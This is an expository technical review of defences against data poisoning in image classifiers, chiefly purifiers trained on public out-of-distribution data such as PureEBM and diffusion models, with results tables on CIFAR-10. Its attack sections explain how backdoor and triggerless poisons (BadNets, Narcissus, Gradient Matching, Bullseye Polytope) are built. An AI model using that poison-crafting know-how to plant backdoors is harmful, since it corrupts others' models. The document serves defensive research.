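# Defences Trained on Public Out-of-Distribution Data: What They Can and Cannot Protect Against

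## Why defenders use public data from outside the target distribution

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Many defences need clean examples of the same kind of data to compare with the suspect ones, but defenders often have none. They can instead build the defence from public data collected for another purpose. This data shares no examples with the training set and comes from a different distribution, so it may differ in source, style or subject. It is usually called public out-of-distribution (POOD) data, or "outside data" for short.

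A small image classifier shows the problem. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, deer, frog and truck. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives the split as 50,000 images for training, 5,000 from each class, and 10,000 for testing. Suppose a firm scraped those 50,000 training images from the web, and an attacker had altered 1% of them, or 500 pictures. (The scraping is not far-fetched: the UCI Machine Learning Repository notes that CIFAR-10's images did come from the web.) The firm's classifier is the victim model, the altered pictures are poisons, and the data on which the firm trains and uses the classifier is the target data. Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureEBM*, write such a training set as a mixture,

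$$p_{data} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{clean} + \alpha\,p_{poison},$$

where α is the poisoned share, here 0.01. The firm can draw from the mixture but not from its clean part alone.

The attacker can change each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, only up to a perturbation bound, epsilon, typically 8 or 16 steps (8/255 or 16/255). A change of 16 steps is already close to visible, according to *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). That paper presents purifiers, which are models that rewrite each image to remove an attacker's alterations while keeping its content. The firm runs the training, not the attacker, but it does not know which images are poisoned, how many there are, or what the attacker is trying to achieve.

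One per cent is a generous allowance. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the data in web-scale image collections by buying expired domains that the collections still pointed to. Some attacks need to control only slightly more than 0.01% of the data.

### What the poisons do

The best-known poisons plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%, so a buyer testing the model on them would not have noticed the backdoor. Their attacker trained the model, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning somebody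 else's training set. For example, if the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of frogs and labels them as trucks, the model learns to associate the trigger with trucks. The weakness of this method is that anyone who looks through the poisoned images will see that the labels are wrong.

Clean-label poisons remove that clue, because each image is correctly labelled and its alteration is hard to see. This makes the attack much weaker, since a picture of a truck already contains wheels and a cab, and a model can learn from those and ignore the trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, put the BadNets trigger on 25 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the backdoor worked on only 2.6% of test images. Their own attack, Narcissus, replaces the arbitrary sticker with a faint pattern over the whole image, computed partly from public data to push images as strongly as possible towards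 the attacker's class. With the same number of poisons, it worked on 97% of test images when they amplified the pattern threefold at test time.

A triggerless poison makes the trained model misclassify one image that the attacker picks in advance and leaves unaltered. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage and an attacker who wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The system appears to work until that bag comes through.

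Their attack, Gradient Matching, exploits the way neural networks train. Training moves the model's weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples, and the gradient gives that direction. If the attacker could slip the bag into the training set under the label "safe", the gradient from that example would do the job. The attacker cannot, and so alters other, correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points the same way. With $g_{bag}$ for the gradient of the mislabelled bag and $g_{poison}$ for the summed gradient of the poisons, the attacker minimises

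$$1 - \frac{\langle g_{bag},\, g_{poison}\rangle}{\lVert g_{bag}\rVert\,\lVert g_{poison}\rVert},$$

which is zero when the two directions coincide. The calculation uses the weights of a single clean model, yet the poisons carry over to models that the victim trains from scratch. On ImageNet, a database of over a million photographs, altering 0.1% of the images within a bound of 8 was enough.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) assumes a different victim, one who adapts a network trained by somebody else to a new task (transfer learning). In the simplest case, the victim trains only a new final layer. The borrowed network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, which can be pictured as a point in space. Bullseye Polytope alters the poisons until their points surround the chosen image's point, leaving it near the centre. If a linear final layer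 puts all the poisons in one class, it must put every point between them, including the chosen image's, in that class too. The method mostly fails against models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. In a benchmark that the paper cites, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with 26% for Gradient Matching.

Availability attacks aim to make data useless for training. Bhat and colleagues report on one, Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA), that alters every image in the set. A classifier trained on the altered images gets about 11% of test images right, roughly what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Bhat and colleagues give such attacks little attention because the data's owner notices the failure at once. They add that artists can use the same technique to keep their work out of other people's models.

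### Why the firm has no clean images to rely on

Many defences start from a base set, a collection of target examples that the defender knows to be clean. Han and colleagues report that some earlier methods assume a base set of 100 images and several assume 1,000. De-Pois uses a fifth of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

A firm may struggle to find clean images for a defence's base set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) point out in *META-SIFT* that developers increasingly train only on data from untrusted sources, so they have to draw any base set from data that may be poisoned. In their tests, one detector caught 99.95% of poisons with a base set of 100 clean images, but only 3% when one of those images was poisoned. I-BAU, a method for removing backdoors from trained models, cut the attack's success rate to 13% with a clean base set, but the rate rose to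 82% when eight of its 1,000 base images were poisoned.

Those numbers are bad news for the firm. If it draws 100 images at random from a training set with 1% poisons, the chance of at least one poison among them is about 63%. A draw of 1,000 will contain ten or so. (The I-BAU test used traffic signs and BadNets poisons, so the threshold for CIFAR-10 may lie elsewhere.)

Defenders cannot rely on checking data by eye to find poisons. In the META-SIFT inspection study, 48 professional annotators looked at data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels, which is close to chance. They were far better at spotting wrong labels, but clean-label attacks leave the labels correct.

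META-SIFT, an automated method, searches a poisoned dataset for a subset that is safe to trust, and Zeng and colleagues report that it picked only clean images under a wide range of attacks. Han and colleagues instead used its ranking to remove the 1,000 most suspicious CIFAR-10 images, which caught at most 105 of 500 poisons on average. META-SIFT was designed for an easier task, since finding some clean images is easier than finding all the poisoned ones. A firm that needs only a small base set may therefore be able to extract one from its own data. A firm that wants to train a generative model as a purifier probably cannot extract enough, because such models need far more images (Bhat and colleagues used 70,000 for CIFAR-10). Public data exists in that quantity, and an attacker who tampered with the firm's scraped data has not necessarily tampered with the public data.

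Training the purifier on the original, clean CIFAR-10 means its training data contains a clean copy of every image it is supposed to clean, so good results might come partly from memorization. The test is also unrealistic, because a firm that had clean copies would train its classifier on them and delete the rest. Bhat and colleagues include such a purifier in one comparison, but they label it a "cheating" baseline and treat it as an upper bound on what a purifier with outside data could achieve.

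### How far outside the outside data is

Definitions of "out of distribution" vary. Zeng and colleagues, who used the term POOD in the NARCISSUS work for data available to an attacker, required that no class in the public data also occur in the target data. Work on purifiers requires only that the two sets share no images. Out-of-distribution data can therefore be other photographs of the same classes, photographs of other classes, or pictures from another domain altogether, in increasing order of difference.

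The usual outside set for CIFAR-10 is among the mildest departures from the target distribution. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) combined all of CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet images to make a dataset of 270,000. They found the ImageNet categories that correspond to CIFAR-10's ten classes, drew 21,000 images for each class, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The two parts have nearly the same colour distribution. They differ mostly in that the ImageNet images are noisier, are not always centred on their subject, and include cows and goats in the deer class.

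A purifier trained on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 has therefore learned from thousands of images of airplanes, frogs and trucks before it cleans CIFAR-10's images of the same classes. This is a fair test for the firm in the example, since public photographs of trucks are easy to find. The test is much less informative for a hospital or a factory whose images resemble nothing on the public web.

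CIFAR-100 is an example of the second degree. It has 100 classes, including otters, orchids, lamps and tanks, and its images come from the same collection of tiny web images as CIFAR-10's. Han and colleagues trained a poison filter's feature extractor on CIFAR-100, then used the filter to protect CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The filter compares each suspect image with a few verified ones, by default 20 clean images and two confirmed poisons on CIFAR-10, so it relied mostly, but not entirely, on outside data. Against triggerless attacks, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average on CIFAR-10 and 126 of 250 on Tiny ImageNet. The victim's architecture and the number of classes also differed between the two tests, so the distribution gap may not be the cause of the lower detection rate.

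The line between "same classes" and "other classes" is not always clear. CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks, but CIFAR-100 has a class for them. The NARCISSUS experiments paired CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as class-separated data, although Tiny ImageNet has a bullfrog class and CIFAR-10 has a frog class. Datasets also can't be ranked on a single scale of distance from the target. CIFAR-100 shares its source with CIFAR-10 but not its classes, while CINIC-10's ImageNet part shares the classes but not the source. Which is closer to CIFAR-10 depends on what a defence learns from its training data.

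There is no such doubt about the third degree. Bhat and colleagues also trained purifiers on Flowers-102 (photographs of flowers) and LFW (photographs of faces), and used them to clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Target data | Outside data | Defence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet part of CINIC-10 | Purifier, Bhat and colleagues | Same ten classes, other photographs |
| CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | Purifier, Bhat and colleagues | Same ten classes, other photographs |
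| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Filter, Han and colleagues | Other classes, same parent collection |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech-256, photographs in 256 object categories | Purifier, Bhat and colleagues | Different class list and source |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers-102; LFW | Purifier, Bhat and colleagues | Another domain |

CINIC-10 contains all of CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 counts as outside data for a victim model trained on CINIC-10 only if its training set excludes the CIFAR-10 images.

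### Where outside data comes in, and how to score a defence

The firm could use outside data at several stages. Before training, it can purify the scraped images or filter out suspicious ones. Once the classifier is in service, the firm can clean each incoming picture to try to remove any trigger. If the classifier already has a backdoor, the firm can try to repair the weights by training further on trusted data. To protect privacy, it can mask the classifier's outputs, changing the confidence scores so that outsiders cannot work out whose pictures were in the training set. These uses place different requirements on the outside data. For example, data for a purifier must show what natural images look like, whereas data for weight repair must activate the parts of the network that contain the backdoor.

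Two numbers describe how well a defence against poisoning works. Natural accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked test images that the victim model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the attacker's chosen output, and how one counts it depends on the attack. For a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the experimenter adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the attacker's class and computes

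$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered images classified as the attacker's class}}{9{,}000}.$$

A triggerless attack targets a single chosen image, so one trained model shows only whether the attack succeeded or failed. To measure a success rate, the experimenter has to repeat the poisoning and training many times. Bhat and colleagues did this 100 times for Gradient Matching. Han and colleagues did it 20 times per setting, so each success moves their reported rate by five percentage points.

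Attack success and natural accuracy are each hard to interpret alone. FLARE, a filtering defence in Han and colleagues' comparison, cut Narcissus's success rate from 91% to under 5%, but it discarded so much clean data that natural accuracy fell from 95% to 54%. The attack's success rate without a defence also matters, and it varies a great deal between experiments. With 500 poisons and a bound of 8, Gradient Matching succeeded in 44% of Bhat and colleagues' trials and 75% of Han and colleagues'. For Narcissus, the two teams report 44% and 91%. Bhat and colleagues' Narcissus figure is an average over all ten classes the attacker could choose, measured without amplifying the trigger at test time. Success varied widely between classes, reaching 94% for the class on which the attack worked best.

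## Removing poison with an energy-based model trained on other images

An energy-based model is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a single number, called the energy. The energy is low for images that resemble the network's training images and high for unlikely ones, such as random static. A defender can clean a poisoned photograph by changing its pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the energy, adding a little random noise, and repeating both steps about 150 times. Pooladzandi and colleagues published this defence, PureEBM, in May 2024. They trained versions of the model on different sets of images, including one that shared nothing with the target data, so their experiments directly test whether the defence works with outside data.

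### How the model learns what images look like

The model turns energy into probability with the formula

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-G(x))}{Z},$$

where x is an image, G(x) is its energy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so x is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An image whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. Computing Z would mean adding up exp(−G) over every possible image, which no computer can do. Purification never needs it, because Z is the same for every image and so has no bearing on which changes make an image more probable.

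Training aims to make the real images as probable as possible. If it only lowered their energy, the network could give everything a low energy and learn nothing. It therefore also raises the energy of synthetic images, which it draws from the model itself. With θ for the network's weights, x⁺ for real images and x⁻ for synthetic ones, each training round moves the weights against the gradient

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta G(x_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta G(x_i^{-}).$$

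As the synthetic images become more like the real ones, the two averages converge and the updates shrink. The procedure uses no labels, so nobody has to sort the public images into the firm's classes before training.

The synthetic images come from a rule called the Langevin update, which also does the purifying later:

$$x' = x - s\,\nabla_x G(x) + \sqrt{2s}\,\varepsilon.$$

The gradient of G with respect to the image gives the pixel changes that raise the energy fastest, and the rule takes a step of size s in the opposite direction. It then adds fresh random noise ε to every pixel. Without the noise, the image would move to the nearest energy minimum and stay there. If the noise has this strength and the steps are small enough, a long run visits images in proportion to their probability p(x).

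Pooladzandi and colleagues took the training recipe and most of the theory from *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), which used an energy-based model to clean test images. Training starts with a bank of random-noise images. Each of the 150,000 rounds takes a batch from the bank, applies 100 Langevin updates, adjusts the model's weights and puts the updated images back. Such models often produce realistic images after a short run of updates but garish, oversaturated ones after a long run. To prevent this, Hill and colleagues trained with Adam, a fast optimiser, for the first 50,000 rounds and then switched to plain gradient descent with a low learning rate. When they used Adam throughout, long runs of the purifier spoiled the images so badly that the classifier could no longer recognise them.

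In their set-up, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise in each update has a standard deviation of 0.01, which makes s equal to 0.00005. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about 2.5 levels. If nothing counteracted it, the noise from 150 updates would build up to about 31 levels, nearly four times a typical poison's bound of 8, so the gradient has to keep pulling the image back. Hill and colleagues found that samples looked realistic only when the gradient and the noise were roughly in balance. Weaker noise gave oversaturated images, and stronger noise gave grainy ones.

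### Purifying a training set

Once the firm has a trained energy-based model, the defence itself is short:

1. Take every image in the scraped training set, suspicious or not.
2. Apply the Langevin update T times, leaving the model's weights alone.
3. Replace the original image with the result and keep its label.
4. Train the classifier on the new images in the usual way.

The firm purifies all 50,000 training images because it doesn't know which 500 contain poison. It does not purify the images the classifier receives after deployment. The purifier uses no information about the classifier or the attack, so the firm can train any number of models on one cleaned dataset. Bhat and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 in 923 seconds on Google's TPU chips, compared with 3,690 seconds to train one classifier. Training the energy-based model takes far longer, but the firm would do that only once.

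The number of updates, T, depends on how the victim trains. Pooladzandi and colleagues used 150 for a classifier trained from scratch, 500 when the victim adds only a new final layer to a pretrained network, and 1,000 when the victim adjusts the whole pretrained network (fine-tuning). They chose these values using a purifier trained on CIFAR-10, testing a range on one poisoning scenario for each kind of training. They used the same settings for the purifiers trained on outside data without tuning them separately, so the results below may slightly understate what those purifiers can do.

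### Why it stops at about 150 steps

A Langevin run that went on forever would remove the poison, because its result would no longer depend on the starting image. It would also remove the image's original content, so an image labelled "truck" could end up showing a frog.

A shorter run is useful because of a property called metastability. The energy function resembles a landscape with many basins, and a run usually stays in its starting basin for a long time before it crosses into another. Within a basin, the image keeps its general appearance while its finer details change. The defender wants to stop after the poison has faded but before the subject has. In one experiment, Pooladzandi and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, and even after 50,000 updates the output had low energy but no recognisable content. The subject of a purified image, such as a truck, therefore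 comes from the input.

To see when to stop, they purified poisoned copies of clean images and measured L2 distances (the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences) along the way. Write x for the clean image, δ for the poison, and Ψ(x) for the image after purification. The distance from the purified poisoned image to the clean original, ‖x − Ψ(x + δ)‖, falls until around 150 steps, then rises. Its distance from the poisoned copy, ‖(x + δ) − Ψ(x + δ)‖, grows throughout this stage. Somewhere between 150 and 200 steps, the image becomes closer to the clean original than to the poisoned copy.

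Purification also changes clean images, and ‖x − Ψ(x)‖ measures that damage. It increases steadily with the number of steps, and 99% of the firm's images would be damaged for no benefit. After enough steps, clean and poisoned copies end up equally far from the original. A firm can't measure these distances on its own scraped data because it has no clean originals, so it has to choose T by experimenting on data it has poisoned itself.

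The firm cares about whether the attack works, which the distances alone cannot establish. Pooladzandi and colleagues varied the number of steps for Hyperlight Benchmark, a small network that trains on CIFAR-10 in only ten passes through the data. They used the Narcissus attack and poisoned 1% of the images.

| Purification steps | Narcissus success, average over classes | Narcissus success, worst class | Natural accuracy |
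|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| 25 | 10.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 92.4% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 91.9% |
| 150 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 91.5% |
| 300 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 90.6% |

For this network, 50 steps would have been better than 150, giving almost the same protection and nearly one percentage point more accuracy. Stopping at 25 would have been a serious mistake because the backdoor still worked on 85% of images in the worst class, even though the average looked tolerable. The attack evidently fails well before the poisoned image is closest to the original, so the purifier does not need to remove all of the poison.

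This result does not fit well with the theory that Pooladzandi and colleagues borrowed. Hill and colleagues wrote that short runs do not seem to lose their dependence on the starting image. When they cleaned test images under attack, 100 steps or fewer gave almost no protection, and they settled on 1,500. Yet 50 steps were enough to defeat Narcissus. The two tasks differ, however. Hill and colleagues' attacker tailored an alteration to each test image and took the purifier into account, whereas the makers of these poisons knew nothing about the purifier. A poison also has to influence a whole training run, during which the network can learn from real wheels and cabs instead of the weakened pattern. The starting points may differ as well. Hill and colleagues found that attacked test images had only marginally higher energy than ordinary ones, while Pooladzandi and colleagues report much higher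 energy for poisoned images.

### A small worked illustration

A simplified energy function shows how the same procedure can remove a poison while preserving the picture. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Think of a "direction" as a pattern of pixel changes, such as a fine checkerboard or a gradual lightening from left to right. Let z be an image's distance from the bottom of its basin along one such direction, and suppose that the energy rises as

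$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,z^2.$$

The constant c is the curvature, which is large if the energy rises steeply and small if it rises gently. The slope is cz, so one update without noise gives z′ = z − s·cz = (1 − sc)z. After T such updates, a fraction (1 − sc)^T of the original distance remains.

| Steps | Left in a steep direction (sc = 0.02) | Left in a flat direction (sc = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
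| 150 | 4.8% | 86% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% |

Suppose the poison has length 1 along the steep direction and the picture's content has length 10 along the flat one. (A poison of length 1 is realistic, because with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels produces an alteration of length 1.7.) After 150 steps, about 0.05 of the poison and 8.6 of the content remain. With Hill and colleagues' step size, the noise by then has a standard deviation of about 0.05 along the steep direction and 0.11 along the flat one. The remaining poison is therefore no bigger than the noise around it, while the content is nearly 80 times bigger than its noise.

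A real energy function is not quadratic, although any smooth function is roughly quadratic near a minimum. The example also treats the poison and the content as separate, but a real poison may overlap with features the classifier needs.

### Why other images might serve as well

The training images affect this calculation only through the curvatures. A purifier trained on other images should therefore work on CIFAR-10 if its energy rises steeply along the patterns that poisons add and gently along those in the pictures themselves. The steep rise seems easy to learn from almost any photographs, since few natural scenes have a faint, intricate pattern across the whole frame. The gentle rise probably depends more on the subject of the photographs. If the training images contained no antlers, the energy might rise steeply along whatever distinguishes a deer's antlers from the background, and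 purification would gradually erase them. If this is right, unsuitable training data would reduce natural accuracy before it let attacks through, and the harm would grow with the number of purification steps.

This account is a hypothesis. A direct test would measure how sharply the energy curves along real poisons for purifiers trained on different data. Pooladzandi and colleagues instead measured the curvature of the classifier's training error. The other evidence in their paper and in Bhat and colleagues' paper is indirect.

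JPEG compression discards fine detail by fixed rules, without using any training data. Bhat and colleagues found that a moderate setting cut Narcissus's success to 1.8% and left natural accuracy at 92.9%, almost the same as their energy-based purifier achieved. Much of what makes this poison work must therefore be detail that a generic method can remove without knowledge of the target data. The hypothesis requires this to be true, but the JPEG result does not show that an energy-based model removes the poison for the same reason.

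Pooladzandi and colleagues explain purification differently. If an attacker has altered a picture of a horse to look like a dog to a classifier, they say, sampling replaces the dog-like features with more typical horse features that the model has learned. Taken literally, this would require training images with horses in them. But Bhat and colleagues' purifiers trained only on flowers or faces still suppressed Narcissus on CIFAR-10 while slightly reducing accuracy, so knowledge of the particular class can't be essential.

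One result is hard to reconcile with either explanation. When Pooladzandi and colleagues trained a purifier entirely on poisoned images, it assigned poisoned images almost the same energy as clean ones, yet it still cut Narcissus's success rate to 1.4%. Perhaps the energy still curved steeply around the poison, or the random noise removes more of the poison than either explanation implies.

### The comparison of training sets

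The main test in the PureEBM paper kept the victim's data (CIFAR-10) and the attacks the same and changed only the purifier's training images. The first purifier was trained on CIFAR-10, minus every image that any of the tested attacks altered. That left 45,000 images for the Narcissus experiments, 37,000 for Gradient Matching and 48,000 for Bullseye Polytope. The second was trained on 90,000 CINIC-10 images, of which 70,000 came from ImageNet and 20,000 from CIFAR-10, again without the potential poisons. The third was trained on only the 70,000 ImageNet images, so it shared no training images with the victim.

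Each cell in the table gives attack success, then natural accuracy, both in per cent. The attacker poisoned 1% of the data when the victim trained from scratch and 10% when the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network.

| Victim's training and attack | No defence | Purifier from held-out CIFAR-10 | Purifier from CINIC-10 | Purifier from ImageNet part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Narcissus | 43.95 / 94.89 | 1.27 / 92.91 | 1.43 / 92.90 | 1.39 / 92.92 |
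| From scratch, Gradient Matching | 44 / 94.84 | 0 / 92.26 | 0 / 92.99 | 1 / 92.98 |
| Fine-tuning, Narcissus | 33.41 / 90.14 | 1.98 / 91.40 | 2.97 / 90.99 | 2.02 / 89.78 |
| Fine-tuning, Bullseye Polytope | 46 / 89.84 | 0 / 88.95 | 0 / 88.67 | 0 / 87.52 |

Using outside data did no measurable harm when the classifier was trained from scratch. The Narcissus success rates are so low that the differences between them mean little. A classifier with no backdoor that misclassifies 7% of images would put about 0.8% of all images into any given wrong class, so a rate of 1.3% or 1.4% is not far above ordinary error. The highest rate for any class was also low, at 2.5% with the ImageNet purifier and 2.2% with the CIFAR-10 one. For Gradient Matching, the 1% in the last column is a single success in 100 trials.

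The firm would therefore lose two points of accuracy, from about 94.9% to 92.9%, because of purification in general and not because of the outside data. With Gradient Matching, the purifiers trained on outside data did 0.7 points better than the one trained on CIFAR-10, probably because that CIFAR-10 purifier had the smallest training set of all, 37,000 images. It also preserved less accuracy than the one trained on 45,000 images in the Narcissus experiments.

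The comparison is a weaker test of the distribution gap because the outside sets were about 1.5 to 2.4 times the size of the CIFAR-10 sets, and the extra images may have made up for some of the harm from the mismatch. The mismatch was also mild, because the ImageNet images show the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The difference in size matters less to the firm than to a scientist trying to isolate the cause, since the firm can use more public photographs.

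The results for fine-tuning are less favourable. The ImageNet purifier stopped the attacks about as well as the CIFAR-10 one, but the classifiers lost 1.4 points of accuracy in the Bullseye Polytope experiments and 1.6 in the Narcissus ones. With the CINIC-10 purifier, whose training set included some CIFAR-10 images, they lost only 0.3 and 0.4 points. The 1.6-point loss occurred when the victim had just 500 images to fine-tune on. When it had 2,000, the loss with the ImageNet purifier was 0.7 points if the attacker poisoned 1% of them and 0.4 points if the attacker poisoned 2.5%. Pooladzandi and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope at four levels of poisoning on victims that trained only a new final layer. In these tests, the loss with the ImageNet purifier ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, and no attack succeeded with any of the purifiers.

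These losses are consistent with the curvature hypothesis. Protection held up, and accuracy fell only where the purifier ran for 500 or 1,000 steps instead of 150. But the longer runs all involved small datasets and pretrained networks, and either could explain the loss. A victim model trained on 50,000 purified images can learn to classify slightly distorted images, but one trained on 500 is much less likely to. Varying the number of steps for a single victim model, with purifiers trained on both kinds of data, would separate these explanations.

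Some related results are harder to use as evidence about outside data because the two 2024 papers give the same numbers but describe the purifier differently. Both report that purification left Narcissus with a 7.73% success rate on a classifier trained on CINIC-10, with a natural accuracy of 82.37%. According to Pooladzandi and colleagues, the purifier was trained on CINIC-10's validation images, which come from the same distribution as the victim's data. Bhat and colleagues say it was trained on CIFAR-10. The papers also give the same figures for two other network designs, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, but again describe the purifier differently. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because Pooladzandi and colleagues label each training set separately, and Bhat and colleagues' figures for the ImageNet purifier match theirs.

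### Later work

Bhat and colleagues' paper, a companion to PureEBM, made the ImageNet version its standard energy-based purifier for CIFAR-10 and added purifiers based on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. To make purification faster, the same group's *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the repeated updates with a network that rebuilds each image in one pass from 512 learned components. *PUREVQ-GAN* reports running over 50 times faster than the earlier purifiers and holding Narcissus to a 1.64% success rate, with a natural accuracy of 94.61%, less than half a percentage point below that of an undefended classifier.

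However, Branch and colleagues trained that purifier on the poisoned CIFAR-10 set itself rather than on outside data, relying on the 99% of images that were clean. They write that the group trained its earlier purifiers the same way, but Bhat and colleagues say that theirs learned from ImageNet images. The higher accuracy could therefore come from the new design, from training on the target data, or from both.

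The filter that Han and colleagues published in October 2026 relies mostly on outside data. With the filter in place, Narcissus still succeeded 13% of the time, which looks like a much weaker result than PureEBM's. But they did not test PureEBM or Bhat and colleagues' purifiers, and their version of the attack was about twice as successful before any defence, so the two sets of figures do not show which method would protect the firm better.

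## Removing poison with diffusion models and other image generators

An energy-based model changes a photograph in many small steps. A diffusion model changes it more drastically, by covering it in random noise and then reconstructing it. The noise obscures the poison along with some of the picture's detail, which the model has to fill in from what it learned in training. Bhat and colleagues trained purifiers of both kinds on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, so the two can be compared on the same outside data.

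### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model has a fixed schedule for adding noise, usually 1,000 steps long. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds fresh noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The small number β sets the amount of noise. A single calculation gives the result of the first t steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t).$$

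By the last step α is close to zero and nothing of the image remains. The network learns to reverse the process one step at a time. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, write the reverse step as

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\bigl(x_t + \beta_t\, s(x_t,t)\bigr) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here s, the network's output, is the direction in which a noisy image's probability increases fastest. It plays the same role as the downhill energy gradient in the Langevin update, except that the network learns a separate direction for every noise level.

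A diffusion model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and running all the reverse steps, but to purify an existing picture, the firm adds noise for a limited number of steps and reverses only those. Bhat and colleagues used 75 steps for victims that train from scratch. On the usual schedule, where β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, 75 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 32 levels out of 255, four times a typical poison's bound of 8. This is almost exactly the noise that 150 Langevin updates would build up if nothing counteracted it, but the diffusion model adds it all before restoration begins. Cleaning CIFAR-10 this way took 4,181 seconds, more than four times as long as with the energy-based model.

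### Training on light noise only

Bhat and colleagues trained their purifier on only the first 250 of the 1,000 noise steps, because it never adds more than about 125 steps of noise and so doesn't need to generate pictures from pure static. The resulting model generates unrealistic pictures, but all of its capacity goes into restoring lightly damaged ones. They compared several training cut-offs using Narcissus with a bound of 16 and 1% of the images poisoned. The table gives attack success and natural accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

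| Noise steps in training | Success after 75 purification steps | Accuracy | Success after 150 purification steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.0 ± 6.4 | 91.0 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 4.5 | 88.5 ± 0.2 |
| 250 | 7.1 ± 6.9 | 91.0 ± 0.2 | 4.2 ± 3.2 | 89.6 ± 0.2 |
| 500 | 8.9 ± 7.3 | 90.5 ± 0.2 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 88.2 ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 ± 6.6 | 90.1 ± 0.2 | 5.1 ± 3.2 | 86.8 ± 0.1 |

Bhat and colleagues describe the 250-step model as a significantly better defence, but their results support that only weakly. It lowers attack success by one or two percentage points compared with the full schedule, while attack success varies by three to seven points depending on which classes the attacker chooses. The 250-step model did have the lowest average attack success at all four purification lengths they tried, so there may be a small real gain. The improvement in accuracy is much clearer. It is 0.9 points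 after 75 purification steps and 2.8 after 150, many times the spread in accuracy. Training on light noise evidently helps mostly by preserving the image.

### Where the public data enters

A one-number "image" shows what the purifier takes from its training data. This is an illustration, not a model of real photographs.

Suppose that in the public data, clean values have mean m and variance 1. The firm's clean value is x, the attacker adds δ, and the purifier adds noise of variance v, which gives a noisy value y. The best estimate of the clean value is an average of y and m, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

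$$\hat{x} = \frac{y/v + m}{1/v + 1} = \frac{y + vm}{1+v}.$$

Averaged over the noise, y equals x + δ, so

$$\hat{x} = x + \frac{v}{1+v}(m-x) + \frac{1}{1+v}\,\delta.$$

The restored value keeps 1/(1+v) of the poison and moves v/(1+v) of the way from the clean value to the public mean. The last column uses a clean value of 2 and a public mean of 0.

| Noise variance v | Poison kept | Movement towards the public mean | Clean value of 2 becomes |
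|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 0.4 |

More noise removes more of the poison but also brings in more of the public data. Purification is useful only because real images vary much more in some directions than in others; otherwise the picture would fade as fast as the poison. If the public data has variance s² along a direction and the added noise has variance v, the share of the image kept along that direction is s²/(s² + v). With v = 1, a direction with variance 100 keeps 99% of its content, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 1%. Low-variance directions correspond to the steep directions of an energy function and high-variance directions to the flat ones, so features missing from the public data are at risk here too.

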